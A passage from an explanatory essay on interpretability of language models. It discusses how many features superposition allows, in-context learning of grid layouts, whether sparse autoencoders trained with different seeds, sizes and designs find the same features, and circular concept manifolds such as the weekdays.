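A number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is provably enough to represent m features if at most k are active at once. The proof relies on keeping the overlaps between feature directions small. If no two directions have a dot product above ε/k, then k active features can disturb the reading of any feature by at most ε in total. In a large enough space, random directions nearly always meet this condition, because the chance that two of them overlap by more than μ is at most 2e^(−dμ²/2), where d is the number of dimensions. With μ set to ε/k, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with d/k².

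Garg and colleagues also prove that the layer needs nearly this many dimensions, at least a constant times (k²/log k) × log(m/k). In a smaller space, every large group of features must include a pair in which one feature noticeably disturbs the reading of the other. There are then so many of these pairs that some feature is disturbed by at least 2k others. At least k of those push its reading in the same direction, and an input that activates k of them makes the error too large. The lower bound still holds if a threshold is added to each reading, even when every feature is either on or off. A decoder that can do more complicated calculations needs only about k × log(m/k) dimensions.

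The number of features depends heavily on k. If we set all the constants to 1 and solve the first formula for the number of features, we get e^(d/k²). For a layer of 4,096 dimensions, this gives about 6 × 10²⁷ features if 8 are active at a time, 8.9 million if 16 are, and 55 if 32 are. The last figure is lower than the 4,096 features the layer can hold without superposition. On this rough estimate, superposition stops adding capacity when about 22 features are active at a time.

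Nobody has measured k, the number of features active at once, for a real language model, and the constants affect the estimate just as much. If we accept errors of up to 0.5 and keep the constants from the proof, the random construction guarantees only about e^(d/16k²) features. With 8 features active at once, the estimate falls from 6 × 10²⁷ to 55.

These limits also assume the worst case, in which every reading must be accurate for every combination of k features, even when all the interference adds up. If the overlaps have random signs, they partly cancel, and the typical interference grows with √k instead of k. The number of dimensions needed then grows roughly in proportion to k. Guo and colleagues found something close to this in their toy networks, which only had to do well on average. If readings only have to be right usually, replacing k² with k in the formula raises the estimate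 for a layer of 4,096 dimensions with 32 active features from 55 features to about 4 × 10⁵⁵.

A network may have fewer features than it has room for. Garg and colleagues point out that each neuron in the next layer takes one reading. A layer of 16,384 neurons could therefore read at most 16,384 features individually.

Their results also imply that someone who merges similar directions to remove duplicates from a list might delete a real feature. The probe for a feature need not point in the same direction as the feature. Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has (1, 1). These directions overlap considerably, but the probes (1, −1) and (0, 1) read the strengths of the two features without error. In larger spaces, features can have almost identical directions and still be separately readable, provided that their vectors or probes can be long enough.

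### Whether a list of parts would be enough

Even a modest number of features can form more combinations than anyone could list, so it matters whether a network builds complex concepts out of simple ones. In 1988, Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that human thought must work this way because it is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. We would expect this if the two thoughts consist of the same concepts in a different arrangement, but it would be a strange coincidence if they were unrelated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the broader view behind this argument, that much of thought uses word-like representations with a language-like syntax.

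Fodor and Pylyshyn doubted that neural networks could explain systematicity. Nothing about networks in general rules out one with a node for JOHN LOVES MARY and none for MARY LOVES JOHN. They thought a network could be systematic only by implementing a system of symbols, and then the symbols would explain the systematicity.

With 1,000 names and 100 verbs, there are 100 million thoughts of the form "John loves Mary". A network that treated every thought as a separate unit would need 100 million entries. A systematic network could manage with 2,100, using one direction for each verb and two for each name, one for the person who loves and another for the person who is loved. If each name had only one direction, "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" would have the same sum, which is the binding problem.

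Zhang and colleagues provide recent evidence about composition, although it concerns SAE latents more than the networks themselves. They trained SAEs on an image network's activations for nine kinds of object, leaving out a tenth, a fish called the tench. Combinations of latents could still partly pick out pictures of tench, so at least some of what distinguishes a tench was evidently spread across the latents for other things.

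In the Gemma SAEs, a rule that described the overlap between two latents (the tokens on which both fire) well was found in 31 per cent of cases, compared with 1 to 4 per cent for the tokens on which one latent fires and the other doesn't. Some overlaps were predictable. For example, a latent for ancient names and one for outdated words overlapped on "ancient" and "fossil". Others were surprising, such as a latent for forms of "add" and one for verbs to do with sorting, which overlapped on "add", "insert" and "delete". Some overlaps had no apparent meaning.

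This result gives mixed support to the idea of listing only the individual latents. Latents combine into meaningful concepts that have no entry of their own, so the list covers more concepts than it has entries. But nobody would guess the combined meaning "add, insert, delete" from the names of the two latents. If people have to look up the meaning of each combination separately, the list saves them little work.

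The combinations also differ from the ones people would make. Words beginning with "tw" are a subset of words beginning with "t", and Zhang and colleagues tested 58,104 such pairs of concepts. The best-matching latents had the same relation in only 0.8 per cent of cases. The latent for "tw" tended to fall under the one for "w" instead. These tests don't rule out that a network combines its own features systematically and the SAE trained on it divides them up badly.

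### What a prompt can add

A prompt can define new words or give old words a new role, so a network might acquire concepts as it processes text, without any change to its weights. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, looked for signs of this in the language model Llama-3.1-8B. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", on a 4 × 4 grid and generated a long sequence of words by starting at one word and repeatedly moving to a random neighbour. The model received only this sequence and had to predict the next word.

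With enough text, the model usually predicted a valid neighbour. When the researchers averaged each word's activations in a late layer and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most, the words formed a grid that matched the hidden one. In another test, the researchers arranged the days of the week in a ring in scrambled order. The prompt added this ring without removing the ordinary order of the week. The ordinary order still appeared in the two main directions, and the scrambled ring appeared in the third and fourth.

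Park and colleagues concluded that the model first learned the grid and then used it to predict the next word. The ICLR blog post *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* offers a simpler explanation. An induction circuit consists of previous-token heads, which copy information about each token into the activation of the token after it, and induction heads, which use that information to find what followed the current word earlier in the text. Each word is followed by one of its grid neighbours, so a model can always make a valid prediction by copying an earlier continuation, without a map of the grid.

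Switching off the 32 strongest induction heads reduced accuracy from about 90 per cent to 40 per cent, and switching off the 32 strongest previous-token heads reduced it to 30 per cent. Switching off 32 other heads chosen at random left it at about 85 per cent.

Previous-token heads may also produce the grid in the activations. Because the previous word is always a neighbour, each word's average activation includes a little of all its neighbours. The ICLR Blogposts analysis imitated this by taking 16 random vectors and adding to each one the average of its neighbours' vectors. One round was enough to produce a visible grid. This step raises the cosine similarity between two adjacent words in the middle of the grid from about 0 to about 0.4, and between two diagonally adjacent words there to about 0.1. The similarity stays near 0 for words three or more steps apart.

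In the real model, switching off the previous-token heads disrupted the grid. Switching off the induction heads made accuracy collapse but left the grid visible, so the grid alone is not enough for good predictions. The simple explanation does not account for why the grid appears clearly only after many tokens, even though previous-token heads work from the start of the text.

If copying is the right explanation, the prompt doesn't require any new dictionary entries. The activation for "apple" is a new sum of directions for "apple" and directions for its neighbours as the previous word, all of which could have been in the dictionary before anyone wrote the prompt. The dictionary doesn't need a separate entry for any of the roughly 2.6 trillion different ways to arrange 16 words on the grid.

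Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Belief or Circuitry?* that copying is only part of the explanation. They mixed text generated from a grid with text generated from a ring, using the same 16 words for both, and found the two layouts in directions at right angles to each other. They argue that copying would have blended the two. However, their numbers are less clear than their plots. In their test of the ring alone, a measure that should fall as neighbouring words move closer together rose from 0.785 in a short text to 0.828 in a long one.

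The researchers also transplanted the activation from the end of a grid text into the model while the model processed a ring text. Its predictions switched to neighbours on the grid, even for pairs of words that had never appeared together in the ring text. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the transplant would work even if the original prediction came from copying. An activation in a late layer already contains most of the prediction, and the pairs may have appeared together in the grid text.

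A better test used a single vector, the average difference between grid and ring activations. Adding five times this vector to the activations for new ring texts moved predictions about 45 per cent of the way towards the grid, while random vectors of the same length did almost nothing. Adding the vector worked much less well for pairs that had not appeared in the ring text. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that the model probably both copies and uses some knowledge of the overall layout, which seems a fair reading of the weaker result for those pairs.

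A new concept should also be useful for more than one task. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested this with four open models in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*. All four could continue the sequence of words directly. They did much worse when the sequence was in a user's message and they had to make the prediction at the start of a reply, a few formatting tokens later, even though their activations reflected the grid just as well.

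In a harder test, Lepori and colleagues followed the sequence with several examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the word two places below it on the grid. The models then had to apply the rule to a new word. At best, they were right about 40 per cent of the time on the 4 × 4 grid. When the prompt simply listed each word's coordinates, some models scored above 75 per cent. These models could apply the rule, and their activations contained the grid, but they usually failed to apply the rule to that grid. This resembles what *Epistemic boundedness* calls a syntactic limit.

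GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, reasoning models from 2025, did better with the words in a line but failed with them in a grid. Both Gemini models did almost perfectly when the prompt gave the coordinates. More recent models may be better at working out the grid themselves. A model that writes out its reasoning could also describe the grid in words, whether or not its activations form one.

*origins of concepts* (2020) treats learning a concept as gaining a new representation of a property, with a new vehicle, such as a symbol or a pattern of activity, and a new content. In the grid experiments, "apple" gets a new activation that reflects the word's place on the grid. But if the network can use that activation only to continue the same sequence, describing its content as "the word's place on the grid" goes beyond what the behaviour shows, since "often next to 'bird'" would fit equally well.

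Grids may be a poor test. The ICLR Blogposts analysis mentions 2025 work by Yona and colleagues in which examples in a prompt overrode a word's usual meaning, and this did affect the model's later behavior.

### Learning a word from text

People routinely learn concepts from a sentence or two. Rule and Piantadosi give the example of *fierljeppen*, a Dutch sport in which players vault across a canal on a pole. A language model that had never encountered the word could answer questions about the sport after being given the same explanation. In both cases, the new concept is a combination of old ones, so a list of those older concepts would cover it. A person may still remember the word next week, but the model loses it once the explanation is no longer in its input, unless someone retrains the model or supplies the explanation again.

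Concepts borrowed from other people, as in Rellihan's objection to Fodor, are harder to list. A language model might borrow concepts from the people who wrote its prompt. Suppose someone writes in a prompt that a company has announced a new product called Strawberry, but doesn't describe it. The network could represent the product by combining a general feature for "the thing this text has just introduced" with the directions for the name, so it needs no feature specific to this product. The same combination would stand for a telephone in one prompt and a drug in another.

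It is an open question whether a language model is connected to the world in the right way to borrow concepts like this. If it is, new prompts could keep extending what the network can represent without changing its weights or its list of features. Similarly, the English word "this" has one dictionary entry, but there is no limit to what speakers can use it to point to.

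## Whether separately trained dictionaries find the same features

If a network has one correct list of features, separate attempts to find it should produce similar dictionaries. Agreement would not prove the list right, because two dictionaries can share a mistake. But if dictionaries keep disagreeing, either the training is unreliable or there is no single list to find. The simplest test is to train two SAEs on the same activations with different seeds, the numbers that determine their random starting weights. Researchers have also varied the dictionary size, the training texts and the SAE design.

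### Matching one dictionary with another

The latents in a dictionary have no natural order, so latent 12 in one SAE may correspond to latent 9,000 in another. Researchers usually pair latents by the cosine similarity of their directions, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles.

The simplest way to match latents between two dictionaries is to pair each one with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, but several latents can then have the same neighbour. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, instead use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They count a latent as shared only if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights give it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both. The choice of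 pairing rule seems to matter little. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tried both rules and got sets of matched latents that overlapped by 98 per cent.

Whether two latents count as the same feature depends on the cosine threshold for a match. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. In a space of 768 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero, so a match at 0.7 is almost never due to chance. But the two latents may still stand for different things. If the directions for "pet" and "cat" are at right angles, a latent halfway between them has a cosine of 0.707 with each, so it would count as a match for "pet" at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.75.

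Gerasimov and colleagues found that a higher threshold reduced the number of recurring latents for every SAE design they tried but did not change how the designs ranked. Leask and colleagues used a threshold of 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for the larger Gemma 2 2B. Percentages from different studies are therefore only roughly comparable.

Cosines can also be high simply because a layer's activations have a large average, which makes directions built from them all lean towards that average. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, clustered the activations of the small language model Pythia-160M and compared the cluster centres. The mean cosine between centres was 0.36, but it fell to 0.002 when they first subtracted the average activation.

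### Changing only the seed

Early results suggested that separately trained dictionaries find similar features. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that training was robust to the random seed, and Paulo and Belrose cite earlier work in which GPT-2 dictionaries shared more than 90 per cent of their latents. Those dictionaries were fairly small and came from ReLU SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty.

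Paulo and Belrose trained larger Top-k SAEs. Two of them, with 32,768 latents each, were trained on the same 8 billion tokens of Pythia-160M activations in the same order, but only 42 per cent of the latents had a counterpart in the other dictionary. For SAEs with 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. Most of the cosine similarities were either high or low, so the shared latents were fairly clearly separated from the rest, which Paulo and Belrose call orphans.

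Training more SAEs reduced the share of latents that appeared in only one, but slowly. With nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35 per cent of the latents in each still appeared in no other. That is roughly 103,000 latents in total, more than three times the size of any single dictionary. Merging dictionaries to complete the list would make it grow quickly, with no obvious place to stop.

Many orphans also make sense to people. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and that description scored 0.87 out of 1 at predicting where the latent fired. The algorithm paired it with a latent that fired on fragments inside longer words, and the cosine between the two was only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations but should not be treated as an exhaustive list of what the network uses.

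Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 Top-k SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent had a match in the other SAEs. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, and they differed only in their starting weights. On average, a latent had a match in about 75 per cent of the other SAEs. About half the latents had matches in at least 95 per cent of them, and about a tenth in at most 5 per cent. With more training, the share of latents that almost never had a match fell, but levelled off at around 8 per cent.

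The unreliable latents, those that almost never reappeared, contributed less to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed some of the reliable latents from the reconstruction, and separately removed four times as many unreliable ones, more than enough to make up for their firing less often. Removing the reliable latents did much more damage to both the reconstruction and the predictions. According to the automatic descriptions, unreliable latents tended to respond to spellings, such as "Tro" at the start of a word, while reliable ones more often responded to phrases such as "no longer". Using only the descriptions, GPT-5 could tell the two kinds apart with 88 per cent accuracy.

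So a list made from one SAE probably contains most of what matters for predicting the next word. But it could still miss a rare but dangerous feature, because a feature that has little effect on average can have a large effect on a few inputs.

### Different latents in the same region

Two dictionaries may have different latents that cover the same part of activation space. For example, a network might have twenty features whose directions all lie in one plane. Many sets of directions can cover that plane about equally well, so two SAEs may learn different sets.

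Gerasimov and colleagues built a dataset with 80 features spread throughout a 32-dimensional space and another 20 in a single plane, and made eight active at a time. SAEs trained with different seeds found the 80 nearly every time. The latents for the other 20 reappeared only about 25 per cent of the time, although the SAEs kept finding the plane itself. The uniqueness theorem for atomic features does not cover this case, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent. The researchers partly recovered the 20 individual features by using the SAE's errors and knowing how many features to look for.

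In GPT-2, the unreliable latents also occupied a smaller region than the reliable ones, and the region from one SAE was a good fit for the latents of another. This suggests that some of the disagreement comes from different choices within a shared region. But Gerasimov and colleagues measure the region at about 450 to 500 effective dimensions out of 768, so sharing it is a much weaker form of agreement than finding the same latents. They also say that their evidence doesn't show that every unreliable latent arises this way.

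If this explanation is right, some entries in an inventory should be regions with no preferred set of directions inside them. Training the SAE again with another seed would not make those entries more precise.

### Interpretable latents in an untrained network

Being able to make sense of most of a dictionary's latents does not show that the SAE has found the network's concepts. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing, and automatic methods still produced plausible descriptions of the latents. A random network's activations depend on the words in its input, so a latent can respond to a recognisable pattern in the text without the network having learned to use that pattern.

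Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment with an untrained GPT-2 and also checked whether the latents recurred across separately trained dictionaries. Many of the latents' descriptions again scored highly, but the share of latents that reliably recurred fell sharply. Checking for recurrence can therefore reveal a problem that description scores miss.

This counts against using interpretability alone to decide which entries belong on the list. The latents from a trained network may still be meaningful, because they recur far more often. But recurrence doesn't prove that a network uses a feature, since two SAEs could both pick up a strong pattern in the activations that later layers don't use.

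### What changes when the dictionary grows

A larger dictionary might just add entries to a smaller one, or it might divide up the same information differently. Leask and colleagues developed a method called stitching to distinguish these cases. They added one latent at a time from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. If the error fell, the latent supplied information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it rose, the smaller SAE already covered the same information, which the stitched SAE now included twice.

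Of the 1,536 latents in one GPT-2 dictionary, 879 resembled a latent in a dictionary half the size and 657 did not. One of the 657 fired on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest latents in the smaller dictionary had cosine similarities of only about 0.3 with it. The smaller dictionary was always less accurate than the larger one, but the gap was 62 per cent larger on inputs where the "make sure" latent fired.

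New latents of this kind show that the smaller dictionary was incomplete. They are compatible with a single correct list, because a larger dictionary should find more of it. Latents that cover the smaller dictionary's material in a new way are harder to reconcile with one list. In the best-known cases of feature splitting, one latent becomes several narrower ones. For example, Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, in a smaller dictionary and three in a larger one: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text.

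Feature absorption, which David Chanin and colleagues described in 2024, is harder to notice. A dictionary might have a general latent for words that start with L and a specific one for "lion". Both should fire on "lion". But if the direction of the "lion" latent includes some of the "starts with L" direction, that latent can represent both features, and the SAE needs one fewer active latent. The general latent then doesn't fire on "lion", and someone who relied on its label would wrongly conclude that the network had not registered the word's first letter.

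Absorption probably isn't the main reason SAEs trained with different seeds learn different features. Paulo and Belrose point out that longer training increases absorption, yet it also makes the SAEs' features more similar.

Some latents in larger dictionaries are close to several latents in a smaller one, which suggests that the larger SAE has combined them. Leask and colleagues therefore trained the second SAE that broke up the Einstein latent. They trained it on the 49,152 latent directions of a GPT-2 dictionary, using 2,304 parts in total and about four for each latent. The parts resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct latent out of five 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

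However, the parts accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions. Combinations of broader latents therefore overlap with the larger dictionary's latents but leave out nearly half of what distinguishes them. Leask and colleagues are right that a latent need not be atomic, but their decomposition doesn't show that the parts it finds are atomic.

### Testing the atomic theory

If the atomic theory is right, a small dictionary should contain the most common atoms, and a larger one should contain those and some rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, using SAEs of nine sizes from 512 to 131,072 latents. They matched latents one to one at a threshold of 0.7.

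In the dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 73 per cent of the Gemini directions and 69 per cent of the Nemotron directions had a match in all five larger dictionaries. When the researchers instead matched latents by how strongly they fired on the same texts, the figures were 60 per cent for Gemini and 66 per cent for Nemotron.

The results for 4,096 latents are more favourable than some others. With 512 latents, 59 per cent of the Gemini directions and 51 per cent of the Nemotron directions persisted. With 32,768, 48 and 39 per cent did, even though only two larger dictionaries were left to match.

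As expected, common latents generally persisted more often than rare ones. Peng and colleagues compared randomly chosen pairs of one persistent and one non-persistent latent in dictionaries of 16,384 to 65,536 latents. The persistent latent was more common in 80 to 92 per cent of pairs. The link was weaker in the smallest dictionaries.

The theory also predicts that dictionaries trained on different texts will share the atoms that are common in both. The researchers split their datasets in two ways, once by whether they were built from Wikipedia and once at random into two groups. They trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on each of the four groups and one on the full collection. Across pairs of these SAEs, between 26 and 59 per cent of the directions matched. Some of this overlap may come from shared data, since the full collection contains all the other groups.

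For comparison, they used principal components, which are directions at right angles to one another, ranked by how much the activations vary along them. At most 15 per cent of these matched across training data, and the median was 1 per cent, so similar data alone doesn't guarantee matching directions. But principal components are a weak baseline, because when two of them account for nearly equal variation, a slight change in the data can rotate both. An SAE trained on an embedding model with random weights would be a useful second comparison.

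The third prediction was that broad features lost at medium dictionary sizes should return at larger ones, and the latent for words beginning with "a" did return. Peng and colleagues also looked beyond the categories they had chosen in advance, searching the largest Gemini dictionary for pairs of latents in which the broader one usually fires when the narrower one does. They found 114,762 pairs, some of which link into chains such as food, potatoes and hash browns, or music, jazz and John Coltrane.

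In the test on places, the SAEs couldn't reliably detect a city's continent from its name alone, so the researchers embedded the question "what continent is [city] in" instead. The features an SAE appears to have recovered can depend on how the input text is phrased.

### Molecules made of atoms

Peng and colleagues explain both splitting and absorption by supposing that small dictionaries learn "molecules", single directions that mix several atoms. If two atoms often occur together, one latent for the mixture takes up less space in the dictionary than two separate latents.

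One latent in the Gemini dictionary with 4,096 entries fires on the word "transform", but also on a question about whether Autobots are stronger than Decepticons. A combination of 17 latents from the dictionary with 131,072 entries approximates its direction with a cosine similarity of 0.975. A latent for "transform" has the largest weight, 0.68. Latents for the Transformers franchise, change in general and electrical transformers have weights between 0.16 and 0.20, and one for mathematical transformations has a weight of 0.06.

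The account also explains how a general latent can keep its direction while losing many of its inputs. In the dictionary with 2,048 latents, the direction of the general "a" latent was already close to its direction in the largest dictionary. But the latent for words beginning with "ab" was roughly 0.85 of an "ab" direction plus 0.36 of the general "a" direction. Because the "ab" latent already supplied some of the "a", the general latent rarely needed to fire on those words. Comparing directions alone would miss this effect, which is called absorption.

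If latents in small dictionaries share atoms, their directions should overlap, and the overlap should shrink as the dictionary grows. Among the latents for words beginning with "a", the median cosine similarity fell from 0.14 in a dictionary of 32,768 latents to 0.008 in one of 131,072.

The weak point is the choice of which latents to treat as atomic. Peng and colleagues assume that the latents of their largest dictionary are. Leask and colleagues instead broke the latents of a large dictionary into parts that resembled the latents of a small one. Each group could describe one dictionary in terms of another, but neither description is enough to tell which dictionary is more basic. That would require evidence from outside the dictionaries, such as which directions the network's later layers use.

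### Whether the findings conflict

Peng and colleagues also trained second copies of three Gemini dictionaries with different seeds. Their results can be compared with those of Paulo and Belrose:

| Latents in the dictionary | Matched in a second seed | Matched in every larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 (92%) | 303 (59%) |
| 4,096 | 3,564 (87%) | 2,974 (73%) |
| 32,768 | 17,856 (54%) | 15,881 (48%) |

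With 32,768 latents, 54 per cent matched across seeds, while Paulo and Belrose found 42 per cent for the same number. The two results are reasonably close, given that Paulo and Belrose studied a different kind of network and defined a match more strictly. The first column of percentages shows the decline that led them to say that SAEs seem to diverge as they grow. Yet the number of matching latents rose from 470 to 17,856, as Peng and colleagues would expect. The measurements are compatible, and the dispute is mostly about what the unmatched latents are.

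On the atomic theory, orphan latents are molecules, or rare atoms that the SAE has not yet learned reliably. Paulo and Belrose see them as alternative ways of dividing up the same space, none of them privileged. Orphans tend to fire less often than shared latents, which gives the atomic theory some support. Gerasimov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2, where reliable latents fired on 0.44 per cent of tokens on average and unreliable ones on 0.18 per cent. But an SAE trains on more examples of common patterns, so it could learn them more reliably whether or not they are atoms. Paulo and Belrose also found many orphans that fired more often than typical shared latents.

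A better test would be whether large enough dictionaries leave almost no latents unmatched. If there is a finite list of atoms, dictionaries large enough to hold all of them should agree almost completely, provided training works well. In the Gemini dictionaries, the number of latents without a match in the second seed rose from 42 to 14,912 as the dictionaries grew, faster than the number with a match. Either these dictionaries are still far too small, or something other than size is causing the disagreement.

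In the language models that Gerasimov and colleagues studied, the effect of enlarging the dictionary varied. At layer 4 of Pythia-160M, doubling the dictionary from 32,768 to 65,536 latents reduced the number that almost never reappeared from about 3,600 to 3,200. At layer 7, the same change increased it from about 3,100 to 30,700. These results come from the residual stream, where Peng and colleagues have not yet tested their predictions, and they give reason to doubt that scaling up will have the same effect everywhere.

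### How far better training helps

The design of the SAE makes a large difference to how often latents recur. Hindupur and colleagues argued in 2025 that each design favours concepts with a certain geometry, so two designs could disagree even if both were perfectly trained. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several designs on the same layer of GPT-2, all with 16,384 latents:

| Design | Active latents per token | Variation explained | Latents in at least 95% of other runs | Latents in at most 5% |
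|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Hierarchical Top-k | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| Top-k | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

JumpReLU learns a separate cut-off for each latent, and hierarchical Top-k trains one dictionary to work with several numbers of active latents. In this comparison, the designs that reconstructed activations better had less consistent latents. The designs' order of consistency may not hold generally. Brzozowski and Chung point out that Xiangchen Song and colleagues found Top-k more consistent than ReLU, and that different numbers of dead latents may explain some of the disagreement.

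Choosing k correctly is the remedy that follows most directly from the atomic theory, but consistency is a poor guide to the right value. In GPT-2, raising k from 32 to 80 lowered the share of reliable latents from 62 to 50 per cent. When Peng and colleagues raised k to 128 in their smaller dictionaries, the share of persistent directions fell in five of six cases, although the change also stopped the "a" latent from disappearing.

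In the "pet", "cat" and "dog" example, an SAE that may use only one latent per input does best with "pet cat" and "pet dog". Every seed could find these two latents, so the dictionaries would agree even though each latent combines two features. David Chanin and colleagues suggest choosing k, the number of latents allowed per input, so that the learned directions overlap as little as possible. This avoids the problem in the example but could mislead where the network's real features overlap, which Garg and colleagues showed is possible.

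Matryoshka SAEs, which Bart Bussmann and colleagues proposed in 2025, deal with splitting more directly. They contain a series of nested dictionaries, each of which must reconstruct the activations using only its own latents. The smallest has room only for broad latents, which must still reconstruct the activations on their own even when larger dictionaries add narrower ones. This should make it harder for a narrow latent to fire in place of a broad one. But the researcher chooses the sizes of the nested dictionaries, so the resulting levels may not match any in the network. Peng and colleagues suggest that ordinary SAEs may need less of this help once they are large enough.

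Archetypal SAEs are meant to make dictionaries more consistent. Thomas Fel and colleagues, who introduced them in 2025, required every direction to be close to a weighted average of representative data points and reported much better agreement between runs. Brzozowski and Chung found that those runs had all started from the same directions, so the dictionaries agreed perfectly before training.

When Paulo and Belrose gave an ordinary Top-k SAE for Pythia-160M the same fixed initialization, its runs agreed more closely than those of the archetypal SAE. With different initializations, the average distance between the archetypal SAEs' latents, measured as 1 minus the cosine, fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 during training. For ordinary Top-k SAEs it fell to 0.17, so the archetypal constraint had made agreement worse. They tested only one layer of one small model, but shared initialization can affect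 other comparisons too. Google DeepMind used the same seed for every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection, and Paulo and Belrose suspect that this helped other researchers find good matches between the dictionaries of neighbouring layers.

*Aligned Training* (2026), also by Brzozowski and Chung, reports a more promising change, which is to align the weights that detect a latent more closely with the direction the latent adds to the reconstruction. In an ordinary SAE, the two can diverge during training. Aligning them more closely improved agreement between seeds for both ReLU and Top-k SAEs.

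Another option is to train many SAEs and combine them. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from their GPT-2 runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from the 16,384 that recurred most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unreliable latents. A dictionary built from the latents that recurred least often did worse than one that started from random directions. Pooling therefore gives a more dependable list, but it leaves out latents that only one or two runs found. Some of those may be real, such as the one for country names in Supreme Court citations.

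## Whether concepts are separate directions or points on a curve

Separately trained dictionaries might also disagree because some concepts don't divide into the distinct items a list needs. Between any two shades of colour, for example, there is another shade. A concept manifold is a curve or surface in activation space along which a concept varies continuously. If a network stores colours on such a manifold, it isn't obvious what a dictionary should list.

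### The circle of weekdays

The best-known candidate for a concept that lies on a curve is the days of the week. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped SAE latents that pointed in similar directions, rebuilt activations from one group at a time and plotted the results. In GPT-2, the seven days formed a circle in calendar order in the plot for one group. The months and the years of the twentieth century did the same in the plots for other groups. Days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B, a larger language model.

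A circle takes up two dimensions, so it might just be two ordinary features. Engels and colleagues call a two-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation of the axes splits it into parts that are independent, as latitude and longitude roughly are, or that never occur together, like two breeds in one dog. A circle is not reducible, because the horizontal position limits the vertical position to two values and both are usually needed. Since real activations rarely fit these definitions exactly, the researchers scored how irreducible each of 1,000 groups of GPT-2 latents was. The three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th.

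To find out whether models use the circles, researchers gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 weekday problems right and 125 of 144 similar problems about months. Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10, so a model can have the circles without being able to do this arithmetic.

The researchers then moved the activation for the starting day to another day's place on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers of Mistral and Llama, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation for the other day. When they tried points across the plane in Mistral, the angle largely determined which day the model output.

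### Counting directions on a curve

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah points out that the linear representation hypothesis had combined two separate claims, that features add up and that each feature is one-dimensional. A circular feature conflicts only with the second claim, because an activation can still be a sum in which one term is a point on a circle.

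Each point on the circle also has its own direction, the arrow from the origin through that point. Moving along the arrow makes the feature stronger or weaker without changing its meaning. If the circle is continuous, there is an arrow for Tuesday, one for Wednesday and one for every moment in between. Counting each arrow as a feature would give infinitely many features from a single circle.

But none of these arrows is special. Olah suggests that a few one-dimensional features could probably serve as axes for the whole manifold. A flat circle needs two axes, or four latents, because a latent's strength can't be negative. The same circle therefore counts as infinitely many features if we count arrows, two if we count axes, and one if we count the whole circle. The uniqueness theorem can't determine which axes are right, as with other features that share a plane.

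An alternative is to list the manifolds. An activation would then be a sum of points, one from each active manifold, and an ordinary feature would be a manifold that is a straight line. Weekdays would be a single entry, with a rule for finding the position on the manifold. Such a list could be finite even though each entry covers infinitely many points.

Some evidence suggests that manifolds are more stable across SAEs than latents are. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs of different designs trained on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The latents' directions matched poorly, but the SAEs' codes for activations from a particular manifold had very similar arrangements. The researchers had chosen those manifolds in advance, so the result shows that the SAEs represent known manifolds with similar shapes, but not that they would produce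 the same list of manifolds.

Bhalla and colleagues also suggest that manifolds explain why dictionaries trained with different seeds differ, since many sets of latents can cover the same curve. This can't fully explain the differences when the curve is a flat circle. If two SAEs each place 24 evenly spaced latents around the circle, every latent is within 7.5 degrees of one in the other dictionary, so their cosine similarity is at least 0.99, far above the usual threshold of 0.7. Even if each SAE has only four latents, spaced 90 degrees apart, every latent is within 45 degrees of one in the other dictionary, a similarity of at least 0.707. Some latents would lack a match only if the curve bent through more dimensions or the SAEs used different numbers of latents to cover it.

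### How an SAE divides up a curve

Bhalla and colleagues say that an SAE captures a manifold if one small, fixed set of latents, S, can rebuild every activation h on it to within a chosen error ε:

‖h − Σ zᵢdᵢ‖ ≤ ε

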